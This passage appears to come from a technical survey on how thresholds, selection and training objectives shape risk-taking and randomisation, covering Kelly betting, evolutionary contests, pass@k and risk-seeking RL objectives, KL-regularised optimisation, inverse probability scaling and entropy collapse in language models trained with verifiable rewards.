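A threshold can also apply to the total over a series of rounds, and then the best action depends on the score so far. Suppose a policy has ten rounds to collect 55 points, using the same two actions as before. Always playing safe yields only 50. Always gambling reaches the target if at least five gambles succeed, which happens 62 percent of the time. The best policy gambles only until safe play would be enough to reach the target, which it does 82 percent of the time. In half of all runs, the first gamble succeeds and the policy plays safe for the remaining nine rounds, so an observer who saw only those rounds would call it risk averse.

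*Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (Taga, Oymak and Shekhar, 2026) examines how a deadline changes the Kelly rule. It studies statistical tests in which an imaginary bettor bets against a hypothesis, and multiplying the starting money by 20 counts as enough evidence to reject it. In one example, the bettor has 20 tosses of a 60/40 coin left and still needs the full twentyfold gain. The Kelly stake of 20 percent succeeds only about 0.09 percent of the time, because even 18 wins and two losses multiply the money by only 17. A stake of 75 percent, which would ruin almost anyone over a long series, succeeds about 13 percent of the time. Staking everything succeeds 7.8 percent of the time, since it requires five wins in a row from the start.

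Bettors ahead of schedule should stake less than Kelly. In another example, the bettor has five rounds left, a 99 percent chance of winning each one, and needs to multiply the money by about 55. A Kelly bettor reaches the target with three straight wins but loses almost everything on a single loss, so the chance of success is 97 percent. At three quarters of the Kelly stake, three wins are still enough and there is time to recover from one loss, so the chance rises to 99.9 percent. When a bettor is roughly on schedule and many rounds remain, staking far from Kelly for much of the time lowers the chance of success.

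Taga and colleagues also trained a neural network to choose between half the estimated Kelly stake, the full stake and the largest stake allowed. Its reward was 1 for reaching the target by the deadline and 0 otherwise, with nothing extra for taking risks. After about 500,000 simulated series, it usually chose the half stake when ahead and the largest stake when behind or short of time. The boundaries between these choices moved with the difficulty of the problem. In an exact calculation for a very hard case, the half stake was never best.

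### Rare large gains

Over a long series of multiplying rewards, variance lowers the geometric mean if everything else is equal. But when two gambles with the same arithmetic mean differ in other ways, the one with higher variance can have the higher geometric mean. For example, suppose one gamble multiplies wealth by 1.65 or 0.55 with equal chance, and another multiplies it by 0.99 in 99 percent of rounds and by 11.99 in the rest. Both have an arithmetic mean of 1.1, and the second has about four times the variance. Yet wealth shrinks by nearly 5 percent a round under the first gamble, which has a geometric mean of 0.953, and grows under the second, which has a geometric mean of 1.015.

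The explanation is skewness, or which side of the distribution has the long tail. Large losses lower the logarithm of wealth far more than equal gains raise it, and nearly all the variance of the second gamble comes from its gains. A sure factor of 1.1 would still beat both gambles, since no gamble has a higher geometric mean than a sure thing with the same arithmetic mean. The second gamble also does poorly under a stricter definition of survival, because wealth has an even chance of falling below half its starting level before the first large gain arrives.

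Rare gains help much less when there is a limit to what one success can achieve. *Navigating Uncertainty* (Calvo, Muñoz and Galla, 2024) models a single mutant in a population of fixed size, in an environment that switches between two states. Residents always have a payoff of 0. A mutant with payoff x beats a resident with probability 1/(1 + e^−x), which stays below 1 however large x is.

If the environment changes quickly, only the mutant's average probability of winning a contest matters. A mutant with a payoff of 1 three quarters of the time and −4 otherwise has a mean payoff of −0.25, worse than the residents', but it wins 55 percent of contests. In a population of 100, its descendants take over 19 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for a mutant with no advantage or disadvantage. If the payoffs are reversed, so that the mutant gets 4 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise, its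 mean payoff is better than the residents', but it wins only 45 percent of contests and has practically no chance of taking over. Selection here favours variance when the rare outcomes are large losses, which is the opposite of the result for growing wealth.

A risky mutant's chance of taking over also depends on how fast the environment changes. In a population of 100, a mutant whose payoffs are 5 and −7, each half the time, has about a 0.5 percent chance if the environment switches constantly. If the environment never switched during the contest, the chance would be about 50 percent, because half of such mutants would arrive in good conditions and take over before conditions changed. In simulations by Calvo and colleagues, this mutant was also much more likely to succeed when the environment switched about once in ten generations. Mutants that were better than the residents on average usually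 gained by reducing their variance, as a bettor who is ahead of schedule does.

### Keeping only the best

Selecting the best performers has nearly the opposite effect on risk-taking to removing every policy that fails. Suppose two policies have normally distributed scores with mean 0, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other of 2. The steadier policy has a 0.79 probability of staying above −2 for ten rounds in a row, compared with 0.18 for the more variable one. But the steadier policy has only a 0.00003 probability of exceeding 4 in a single round, compared with 0.023 for the more variable one. Selecting for ten rounds without a bad score will therefore mostly keep the steadier policy, while selecting for a single outstanding score will almost always keep the more variable one.

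Dekel and Scotchmer (1999), in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, showed that whether winner-take-all contests breed risk-takers depends on how many compete at once. Economists had long supposed that such contests, including patent races, do breed them. In the paper's main model, a huge population splits randomly into groups. Each member draws a score from a gamble it inherited, the highest scorer has as many offspring as the group has members, and the others have none.

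In groups of two, what matters is how often a gamble beats its opponent, and winning by a large margin is worth nothing extra. Consider three types that all average 1 point:

- The steady type always scores 1.
- The moderate gambler scores 1.5 two thirds of the time and 0 otherwise.
- The long shot scores 2.5 one third of the time and 0.25 otherwise.

The moderate gambler beats the steady type two thirds of the time. The steady type beats the long shot just as often, although the long shot takes the most risk. The long shot beats the moderate gambler five times in nine, so none of the three is best in general.

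Larger groups help the long shot because the winning score is likely to be high. In the same model with only the steady type and the long shot, the long shot takes over in any group of five or more. Dekel and Scotchmer prove more generally that, in large enough groups, the winner is the gamble with the better top end, meaning that for every score above some level, it is more likely than the other gamble to exceed that score. A gamble that is riskier than another with the same mean always has the better top end, so the old conjecture is right in large enough groups.

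Selection may not favour the better type when the whole population competes in one contest and a single winner produces the entire next generation. Suppose one type scores 1 or 2 and another scores 0 or 2, each with equal chance. In separate groups, the first type would slowly take over, because in some groups nobody scores 2 and a score of 1 can win. In one large contest, somebody almost always scores 2. The winner is then chosen by luck from the many who did, and if mutations are rare, the population spends about half its time as each type. Risk-takers reliably win such a contest if they have some chance of a score that the other type can never reach.

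An engineer who breeds only from the top scorer in a large evolutionary search is running a contest of this kind. How badly a policy scores when it loses has no effect on the outcome, so this method does almost nothing to remove policies that often fail badly, though it does not exactly favour bad failures.

### Training a language model for its best attempt

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, applies the same idea to a single model. It is a sensible target if someone can easily check the attempts and use one that works. When attempts receive graded scores, the equivalent measure is the best score among the k attempts, which rewards variance. The best of eight draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 averages 1.42, while the best of eight with mean −1 and standard deviation 2 averages 1.85, so a policy can improve on this measure while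 its typical attempt gets worse.

When answers are simply right or wrong, training for pass@k mainly changes how much weight each question gets. If p is the chance of a right answer, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, explain that the gradient of pass@k is the ordinary gradient multiplied by k and by the chance that the other k − 1 attempts all fail. For k = 8, this weight is 3.8 when p is 0.1, but only 0.06 when p is 0.5 and less than one in a million when p is 0.9. In practice, the weight can fall to zero. If a trainer samples 16 answers for pass@8 and ten are right, any eight answers must include a right one, so the policy learns nothing from that question.

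As a result, pass@k penalises failed attempts only lightly but does penalise uneven success across questions. The earlier policy that passes each of two tasks with probability 0.7 has an average pass@4 of 0.99, compared with 0.94 for the policy with probabilities of 1.0 and 0.4. Pass^4 ranked the second policy higher.

Neglecting easy questions can lower pass@1. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* points out that raising pass@1 on any single question also raises pass@k, so the two goals can conflict only through parameters that questions share. If learning a hard question damages performance on easy ones, training on pass@k does little to prevent this because it gives the easy ones so little weight. The researchers trained a small mathematics model on pass@8 for 500 steps, in five runs, and tested it on 500 other problems. Pass@8 rose from 83.8 to 85.5 percent, while pass@1 fell from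 70.1 to 67.7 percent. The directions of improvement for the two measures were nearly unrelated at the start, but they slightly opposed each other within 125 steps, and the conflict was strongest at the end.

A gentler approach is to make the training objective risk-seeking. In *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) replace the mean reward on each question with the certainty equivalent (1/β) log E[e^(βr)], where r is the reward and β sets the attitude to risk. This approaches the mean reward as β nears 0 and the best possible reward as β grows large, while a negative β makes the objective risk-averse. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0, a 10 percent chance of being right has a value of 0.10 near β = 0, 0.25 at β = 2 and 0.71 at β = 8.

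The first test of the risk-seeking objective used a toy problem with 100 actions, each with a fixed reward. The policy began concentrated around an action worth 0.6, far from the best action, which was worth 1.0. With ordinary training the policy stayed at 0.6, while with the risk-seeking objective and β of 4 or more it found the best action. Since every action had a certain reward, the only risk came from the policy's own random choices. Once the policy had found the best action, it no longer needed to gamble, so training with a risk-seeking objective doesn't necessarily produce a policy that prefers risk.

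They compared their method on language models with GRPO and three methods that target pass@k. These are the average results for one model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 30.5% |
| GRPO | 21.4% | 37.5% |
| Risk-seeking GRPO | 21.3% | 42.0% |
| Mahdavi and colleagues' pass@k method | 20.4% | 42.3% |
| Chen and colleagues' pass@k method | 20.9% | 41.2% |
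| Walder and Karkhanis's pass@k method | 16.7% | 36.6% |

Across all the models, the risk-seeking version raised pass@32 by about 4 points over GRPO, and for three of them it also raised pass@1 by about 2. Jiang and colleagues attribute the better balance to their objective keeping some weight on questions the model usually gets right. The models' starting points may also explain why pass@1 didn't fall here as it did in the pass@8 experiment. These models began with very low scores, so almost any training on correct answers would help, while the model in the pass@8 experiment already solved 70 percent of its problems.

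Even so, the risk-seeking version was less reliable on some problems. On one of the larger models, 8 percent of problems went from no right answers under GRPO to a success rate of up to 0.4, and 3 percent went the other way. But 3 percent fell from a perfect record to a success rate between 0.6 and 1, and only 1 percent moved in the opposite direction. Under pass@32, the gains far outweigh the losses. Under pass^8, going from 0 to 0.4 on a problem raises the score for that problem by less than 0.001, while slipping from 1 to 0.9 lowers it by 0.57.

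## When a policy should randomise and when it should commit

An agent that maximises expected reward never needs to randomise. If it takes action a with probability π(a), and that action earns r(a) on average, its expected reward is the sum of π(a)·r(a) over all actions. This is a weighted average of the r(a) values and can't exceed the largest of them, so always taking the best action does at least as well as any mixture. The formula is also linear, so each percentage point of probability moved from a worse action to a better one raises the reward by the same amount.

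The result extends to a series of decisions if the agent can see everything relevant and remember what has happened. Wherever a policy randomises, switching to the action with the highest expected total reward from then on can't lower the policy's expected total. Doing this in every situation produces a deterministic policy that is at least as good. *TD3 with Reverse KL Regularizer for Offline Reinforcement Learning from Mixed Datasets* (2022) uses this fact to justify training a deterministic policy. The chance of surviving a series is also an expected reward, with 1 for passing every round and 0 otherwise, so some deterministic policy is optimal for survival too.

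If several actions tie for best, any mixture of them is optimal, so the reward doesn't determine whether the policy randomises.

A deterministic policy is enough against an opponent who never adapts, but an opponent who adapts can exploit it, as when a goalkeeper learns that a striker always shoots left. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train one language model to write subtly wrong reasoning steps and another to detect them. They prove that if both models can randomise, the game has an equilibrium, where neither gains by changing its policy alone. The researchers in the *Pseudomonas* experiment played a similar role to an adaptive opponent, because they excluded whichever form had founded the round.

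Randomising can help when a policy can't tell apart situations that call for different actions. Suppose two rounds look identical, but the first requires going left and the second requires going right. Without memory, every deterministic policy fails one of the rounds, while a policy that goes left half the time passes both with probability 0.25. If q is the probability of going left, the chance of passing both is q(1 − q), which isn't linear in q because q applies in both rounds.

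### Matching the odds

*Beyond Sharpening* (Fan, 2026) describes a group of questions that a model can't yet tell apart. The usual method gives answer A, which is right for 70 percent of them. In the other 30 percent, a subtle condition makes B right. Always answering A scores 0.70 on average, while choosing at random, with A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, scores only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

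Requiring success in every round does not by itself favour randomising. Over ten independent questions from this group, with one answer to each, a policy that always answers A survives with probability 0.7¹⁰, or 0.028, while a matching policy survives with probability 0.58¹⁰, or 0.004.

The ranking changes if the ten questions are certain to include seven with answer A and three with answer B. Always answering A is then sure to fail. A policy that answers A with probability q passes all ten with probability q⁷(1 − q)³, which peaks at about 0.002 when q = 0.7. Randomising helps here only because the policy can't keep count of its answers. One that kept count would do better by committing to a particular order of seven As and three Bs, which succeeds one time in 120 if the questions come in random order.

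Matching also wins when many samples answer each question at once and only the successful ones are copied. Suppose a share q of a large population answers A and the rest answer B. Each sample with the right answer leaves two copies, the others leave none, and the new copies split between A and B in the same proportions. The population then multiplies by 2q when A is right and by 2(1 − q) when B is right.

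| Share answering A | Average score | Chance that one agent survives ten rounds | Population's growth factor per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.028 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.016 | 0.93 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.004 | 1.09 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.001 | 1.00 |

A population that always answers A dies out at the first question whose answer is B, just as a type of seed that always germinates dies out in the first drought.

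Many animals match the odds even when they would get more food by always choosing the better option. *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* notes that, given options that yield food 70 and 30 percent of the time, most animals choose them in roughly those proportions. It suggests that this may be a by-product of a learning rule that evolution favoured for other reasons. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* offers a different explanation, applying Brennan and Lo's model of shared risk to animals that nest either in a valley, where rain drowns all their offspring, or on a plateau, where sun kills them. If 75 percent of seasons are sunny, each animal's best choice is the valley, but the type that grows fastest nests there 75 percent of the time. Matching could have evolved this way, though an animal that still matches in a laboratory,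 where it doesn't share its risk with others, gets less food than it could.

### Betting, hedging and forecasting

The population's long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of the share on the right answer. Let b(a) be how often answer a is right and q(a) the share of samples that give it. With two copies per success and logarithms to base 2, growth per round is

1 + Σ b(a) log q(a) = 1 − H(b) − KL(b‖q)

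Here H(b) is the entropy of the right answers, and KL(b‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from b. It is zero only when the two are equal, so matching is the unique optimum. In the example, H(b) is 0.88 bits, so under matching the population grows by 0.12 bits a round, or a factor of 1.09. A 90/10 split loses a further 0.22 bits, so the population shrinks.

*The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments* (2010) describes H(b) as the growth a population loses to uncertainty even when it knows the odds perfectly. It also notes that the best split doesn't depend on how many offspring each success produces. The formula here applies when every copy bets on one outcome and loses everything if it is wrong. For the seeds in the earlier section, the best fraction was 0.47 rather than 0.6 because dormant seeds survive in both kinds of weather.

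The Kelly bettor with a 60/40 coin does the same thing in another form. At even odds, staking 20 percent of wealth on heads multiplies wealth by 1.2 if the coin lands heads and by 0.8 if it lands tails. Dividing all the wealth 60/40 between heads and tails gives the same factors. *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (2023) shows that in a horse race, a gambler's growth rate is the divergence of the bookmaker's estimate from the true probabilities minus the divergence of the gambler's estimate, so a gambler makes money only by having the better estimate.

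In forecasting, q(a) is the probability that a forecaster reports, and log q for the outcome that occurs is the log score. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning its expected value is highest when the reported probabilities are the true ones. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) constructs a bet whose logarithmic gain equals the log score apart from a constant, so honest reporting also makes wealth grow fastest. A well-calibrated forecast, a Kelly bet and a hedging population can therefore all have the same 70/30 split.

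A policy can be well calibrated and still always give the same answer. In a language model, however, these two goals conflict when the probabilities it samples answers with are also its only record of how likely each answer is to be right, apart from any confidence it states in words.

### Why pass@1 rewards concentration

Another proper scoring rule, the Brier score, makes this conflict easy to measure. In the form Fan uses, it is 2q(a\*) − Σ q(a)², where a\* is the right answer. Half the Brier score is therefore q(a\*) − ½Σ q(a)². Since q(a\*) is the chance that one sample is right, moving the last term across gives

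pass@1 = ½ Brier + ½ Σ q(a)²

The sum Σ q(a)² is the chance that two independent samples give the same answer. It rises when the policy concentrates on any answer, right or wrong.

| Policy | Half the Brier score | Half the chance of agreement | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 70/30 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.58 |

Always answering A is the worse forecast, and it wins on pass@1 only because its samples always agree.

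Fan proves that this is the only way to split pass@1 into a part that is strictly proper and a part that ignores which answer is right. Subtracting only ¼Σ q(a)² from pass@1, for instance, leaves a part that is not strictly proper. If three answers are right 62.5, 12.5 and 25 percent of the time, the best report under that part is 87.5, 0 and 12.5 percent.

Under the identity, pass@1 still gives zero reward for a wrong answer to a single question, because the Brier part, −q(a), cancels the agreement part, +q(a). On any one question, both parts are highest when the policy always gives the right answer. The two parts conflict only across questions that the model can't tell apart, where concentrating on the common answer removes the rarer one.

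The same reasoning gives the best share of A for other objectives in the 70/30 example.

| Training objective | Best share of A |
|---|---|
| pass@1 | 100% |
| GRPO | 100% |
| Maximum-likelihood method with groups of eight | about 72% |
| Log score or Brier score | 70% |
| pass@4 | 57% |

Pass@4 favours spreading answers more widely than the true odds, because repeating A adds little once it has failed. This again assumes that the attempts are independent. A policy that remembered its first answer would say A, then B, and always succeed within two tries.

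A formula in *RL2ML* (2026) explains the middle of the table. The gradient of log p is the gradient of pass@1, plus half that of pass@2, plus a third that of pass@3, and so on. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* points out that ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. Its own method keeps as many terms as the number of samples allows, so it comes close to the log score but still underweights rare answers. Fan calculates that if five answers are right 65, 20, 8, 5 and 2 percent of the time, groups of eight push the last three below 0.03 percent each.

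The Brier score is easier to train on. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) shows that rewarding a policy with 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the probability the policy gave that answer, produces exactly the Brier gradient in expectation. Fan estimates that probability from how many other samples in the group gave the same answer. Fan uses this reward for about the first 80 percent of training, then gradually restores the agreement term to improve single-attempt accuracy.

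Fan tested it in simulations with five possible answers per question. When nothing distinguished the questions in a class, GRPO lowered pass@16 from 0.82 to 0.645, barely above its pass@1 of 0.64. The Brier reward raised pass@16 to 0.90, but its pass@1 was only 0.47. In another simulation, the policy could learn to tell the questions apart, but only slowly. The most common answer was then right on 82.1 percent of questions after training with the Brier reward and 78.7 percent after GRPO, because the Brier reward had kept the rarer right answers available to learn from. Fan built the slow learning into the simulation and had not yet finished testing the method on large models, so it is uncertain how often this benefit occurs in practice.

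### What a KL penalty preserves

A more common way to keep a policy from concentrating is to penalise it for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training. The objective becomes expected reward minus β·KL(π‖π_ref), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Because the penalty is nonlinear, the best policy can be random.

The optimum has an exact form:

π\*(a) = π_ref(a)·exp(r(a)/β)/Z

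Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(a) = β log(π\*(a)/π_ref(a)) + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into β log Z − β·KL(π‖π\*), an identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also uses. The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only at π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum.

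Every answer the reference policy might give keeps some probability, but that probability can be extremely small. In the 70/30 example with an even reference, the odds of A over B are exp(0.4/β). A β of 0.47 would happen to give 70/30, while a β of 0.1 gives 98/2. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, calculate that at a commonly used β of 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as another that was equally likely under the reference policy.

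Under a KL penalty, two right answers that earn the same reward keep the probability ratio they had in the reference policy, because their exponential reward factors cancel. If one was 100 times as common before training, it is still 100 times as common at the optimum, whatever the value of β. An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference, so it makes equally rewarded answers equally likely, but the probability ratio between two answers still grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards.

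GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up outputting only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the original model preferred. The theory explains why training didn't correct that preference. It doesn't fully explain the collapse, because the optimum should preserve the original ratio of 1s to 2s, and any run that settled on 2 had moved away from that ratio. Chance during training probably contributed to the collapse.

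One remedy is to add a bonus to good answers that the reference policy rarely gives. The bonus is β times the logarithm of how much rarer an answer is under the reference policy than a chosen good answer, which exactly cancels the imbalance at the optimum. With β at 0.01, an answer 100 times rarer needs a bonus of only about 0.05. Many runs with this bonus learned to produce 1 and 2 about equally often while still following the required format.

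*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) instead proposes replacing the usual penalty with a different measure of distance from the reference policy. GX-Chen and colleagues found that simply reversing the direction of the KL penalty did not preserve diversity in their tests. Their result is a reason to check which policy a new penalty makes optimal, but it doesn't rule out every alternative.

### Dividing rewards by probability

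Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that the main problem is that policy-gradient training reinforces common outcomes more often, because the policy samples them more often. They show that, for a simple policy with one adjustable score per outcome, the log of the ratio between the probabilities of outcomes i and j changes at the rate pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ, where p is an outcome's probability and a is its reward minus the policy's average reward.

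This can widen the gap in probability between outcomes with equal rewards. Suppose a policy starts with a 20 percent chance of giving one right answer, a 10 percent chance of giving another right answer and a 70 percent chance of giving a wrong one. Under the equation, the first right answer goes from twice as common as the second to about 14 times as common by the time the policy is right 99 percent of the time.

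Every mixture of equally good answers has the same expected reward, so the objective favours one answer only when rewards are unequal. Sinha and colleagues' conclusion that expected reward makes collapse inevitable under any optimisation algorithm is therefore too strong for ties. Natural gradient ascent, which follows the replicator equation, would keep the two right answers at a ratio of 2 to 1. The drift away from that ratio comes from the update rule.

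Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it. If six of eight samples give one right answer and one sample gives a different right answer, each of the six gets a reward of 1/(6/8), or 1.33, and the rarer one gets 8, so both answers receive the same total credit. In the idealised model, the policy settles at probabilities proportional to the rewards, which gives 70/30 in Fan's example. The expected update is the gradient of the log score, so the method leads to the same policy as Kelly betting over the possible answers.

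Proportional probabilities are a poor choice when the policy has only one attempt and rewards vary in size. If one outcome earns 1 and twenty others earn 0.5, the policy produces the best outcome only 9 percent of the time. Adding the same constant to every reward also changes these probabilities, though it would not change which policy maximises expected reward.

Sinha and colleagues first tested the method on a grid with several equally good destinations. In two dimensions, GRPO concentrated on one destination despite an entropy bonus, while the scaled version reached all four. Its distance from the target distribution was about a ninth of GRPO's. In four dimensions, the distance fell much less, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

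Another grid had two outcomes with equal rewards, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by seven. The policy trained with GRPO reached both early in training but ended up reaching the 35-path outcome nearly every time. With inverse probability scaling, the policy reached the two outcomes about equally often, although it still used only a few of the paths to each.

The main language-model test used HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems with many valid answers. Sinha and colleagues trained Gemma-3 4B, a small open model from Google, with a reward of 1 for any valid answer, then measured the share of all valid answers that appeared in its samples.

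| Task | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit observations | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Block structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical rules that fit observations | 9.5% | 60.7% |

The size of the gain depends on the settings. The method estimates probabilities from the sampled group and sets a minimum for them so that rare answers don't get very large rewards. On causal graphs, coverage ranged from 17.6 percent with groups of four to 43.9 percent with groups of 16 and a minimum of 0.2. Raising the group size to 32 with the same minimum lowered coverage to 25.6 percent. The table shows the best of the 15 combinations tried, though all 15 beat GRPO.

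The evidence from drug design is harder to interpret. On a task that rewards molecules for binding to a viral protein and being easy to make, the method found 7,371 distinct molecules scoring above 0.80, while REINVENT, a standard algorithm, found 5,695. On a version that allowed only certain chemical reactions, the method found 1,478 and REINVENT found 1. But when GX-Chen and colleagues ran REINVENT on a task with the same name and source as this restricted version, it found 5,433. The two set-ups must differ in some important way, so the newer experiment may exaggerate the method's benefit.

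Inverse probability scaling also needs outcomes that repeat often enough for a trainer to count them. Final answers and small graphs do, but two long essays are almost never identical, so a trainer would first have to decide which differences between them matter.

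## Entropy collapse in language models trained by reinforcement

Language models usually lose much of their randomness early in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic check decides whether each answer is right. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that policy entropy consistently dropped sharply near the start of training unless the researchers intervened, and that accuracy then levelled off. According to a June 2025 blog summary, they trained eleven models from four families with three algorithms. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73 percent and the models had made 76 percent of their eventual gain in score.

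### How one answer takes over

Policy-gradient training reinforces common answers more often because the policy samples them more often. Suppose a model has two right ways to answer a question, with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.10. In eight sampled answers, the first appears 3.2 times on average and the second 0.8 times. GRPO therefore reinforces the first four times as much, and the gap widens.

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, describe the same feedback as Sinha and colleagues and add a later stage, in which an answer that has fallen far enough behind stops appearing in the samples. An answer with a probability of 1 percent appears in fewer than 8 percent of groups of eight samples. In the other groups, it gets no direct reinforcement and tends to lose probability as the sampled correct answers gain it. Lochab and colleagues call this stage irreversible,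 which is slightly too strong, because the probability never reaches exactly zero and, in a real network, reinforcing one answer can also raise the probability of similar ones.

Researchers tested this account on a toy policy with a short list of possible outputs, three of them correct, so that they could track every probability exactly. When one correct output started out more likely than the others, GRPO eventually concentrated the policy on it. When all three started out equally likely, the policy still concentrated on one of them, but which one depended on chance. Equally likely outputs are rarely sampled equally often. If nine correct answers are drawn from three equally likely outputs, each output appears exactly three times in only 8.5 percent of cases.

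Part of this is what biologists call random drift. Under the replicator equation, two equally fit types keep the same ratio. In a finite population, though, some individuals leave more offspring by luck, and one type eventually replaces the other. Each type's chance of replacing the other equals its initial share. Ordinary policy gradients add a systematic push towards whichever answer is ahead, so the early leader takes over more often than it would through drift alone. Both effects fit the results of GX-Chen and colleagues in the previous section.

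Lochab and colleagues compare the process to a Pólya urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. The urn shows the same rich-get-richer effect but has a milder outcome. Each added ball changes the proportions less as the urn fills, so the colours settle at a random mixture and none disappears. A constant learning rate does not shrink a policy's updates in this way, so some responses can all but disappear.

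### Predicting the change in entropy

The covariance formula gives the change in entropy at a single point in the text, where the model is about to choose a token:

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π(v), Δz(v))

π(v) is the probability of token v, and Δz(v) is how much a training step changes its logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. The covariance is taken over tokens drawn from the policy itself. Entropy falls when training raises the logits of tokens that were already likely, and rises when training favours unlikely ones.

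Suppose a model chooses token A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and only A leads to a right answer, which earns a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.8, so A's reward is 0.2 above average and B's is 0.8 below. If each logit changes by η times that difference, as in natural gradient ascent, the covariance between the tokens' log-probabilities and their logit changes is 0.22η, and entropy falls by about that amount. If only B leads to a right answer, entropy rises by about the same amount. It keeps rising until B reaches a probability of 0.5, then falls as B becomes more likely.

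Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, tested the formula on 44 intervals between saved checkpoints from 11 training runs. It correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of them, with a typical error of 13 percent in the size of the change. The test used the observed logit changes, so it confirms the arithmetic but does not explain why training changed the logits that way.

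This is probably because a pretrained model's likely tokens are usually good ones. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training. There is also little uncertainty to begin with. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied a 3-billion-parameter model learning school mathematics. At the start, one token had a probability of at least 90 percent at 78 percent of positions in the text. After 360 steps, the share of such positions had risen to 92 percent.

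In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of reinforcing successes and discouraging failures separately. The final entropy of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model was 0.015 when they trained it only on answers that scored at or above their group's average, and 0.88 when they trained it only on answers at or below the average. Reinforcing successes therefore seems to cause most of the collapse, while discouraging failures counteracts it.

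### Is accuracy paid for with entropy?

Cui and colleagues fitted a simple curve to the relation between test score R and entropy H:

R = −a·exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. The score rises by 1.07a as entropy falls from 1 to 0.5, and by a further 0.65a as entropy falls from 0.5 to 0. At zero entropy the score reaches b − a, which Cui and colleagues interpret as a ceiling. According to the blog summary, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted scores over the next 200 to within about one percentage point.

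But the curve describes runs in which nobody controlled entropy. In such runs, score and entropy both change quickly at first and then slow down, so a close fit between them doesn't show that a model must lose entropy to raise its score. Jin and colleagues added an entropy bonus that applied whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Their model ended with 17 times the entropy of an ordinary GRPO run and slightly higher average accuracy in mathematics, 45.4 against 45.0 percent. Cui and colleagues also raised scores by slowing the collapse, so the ceiling depends on how the model is trained.

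### Wording, methods and answers

A model asked to add the numbers from 1 to 100 can vary its wording, its method (pairing the numbers or using a formula) and its final answer. Token entropy, which most researchers track, combines all three kinds of variation. Losing variety in wording may be harmless. Losing variety in final answers is simply learning if only one answer is right, but it can be harmful if the task has many valid answers, as in designing a molecule.

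Yu and colleagues show how to separate some of these effects. If p is the chance that a response is right, the entropy of complete responses is

H = h(p) + p·H(right) + (1 − p)·H(wrong)

where h(p) is the uncertainty about whether the response will be right, and the other terms are the entropies among right responses and among wrong ones. Suppose a model is right half the time, using two methods equally often, and otherwise makes one of four equally likely mistakes. Its entropy is 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5 bits. If training makes it right 90 percent of the time and it still uses both methods equally, entropy falls to 1.57 bits and nothing useful has gone. If training removes one of the methods and leaves accuracy at half, entropy falls only to 2 bits. The smaller drop does the damage.

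In their experiments, token entropy was higher in wrong responses than in right ones for all 12 trained models. The difference remained when they compared responses to the same questions, although for two models it was within the margin of error. Some of the entropy that training removes is therefore uncertainty in responses that turn out to be wrong.

They also sorted correct solutions by mathematical method, using a classification that they checked against human judgements. Every trained model they could assess used a narrower range of methods than before training, but the loss was mostly modest. The effective number of methods, which counts a rarely used method as less than one, was between 84 and 99.9 percent of its original value.

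Losses of variety were much larger on puzzles with many valid solutions. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built five sets of such problems, including graph colouring and short Python programs, with a program that checks each response and identifies its solution. They measured variety as the chance that two correct responses to the same problem contain different solutions. This chance fell in 14 of 15 comparisons across the five problem sets and three training methods, with five runs of each. Before training, a 3-billion-parameter model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way. After training with a variant of GRPO, it did so for as few as 22.

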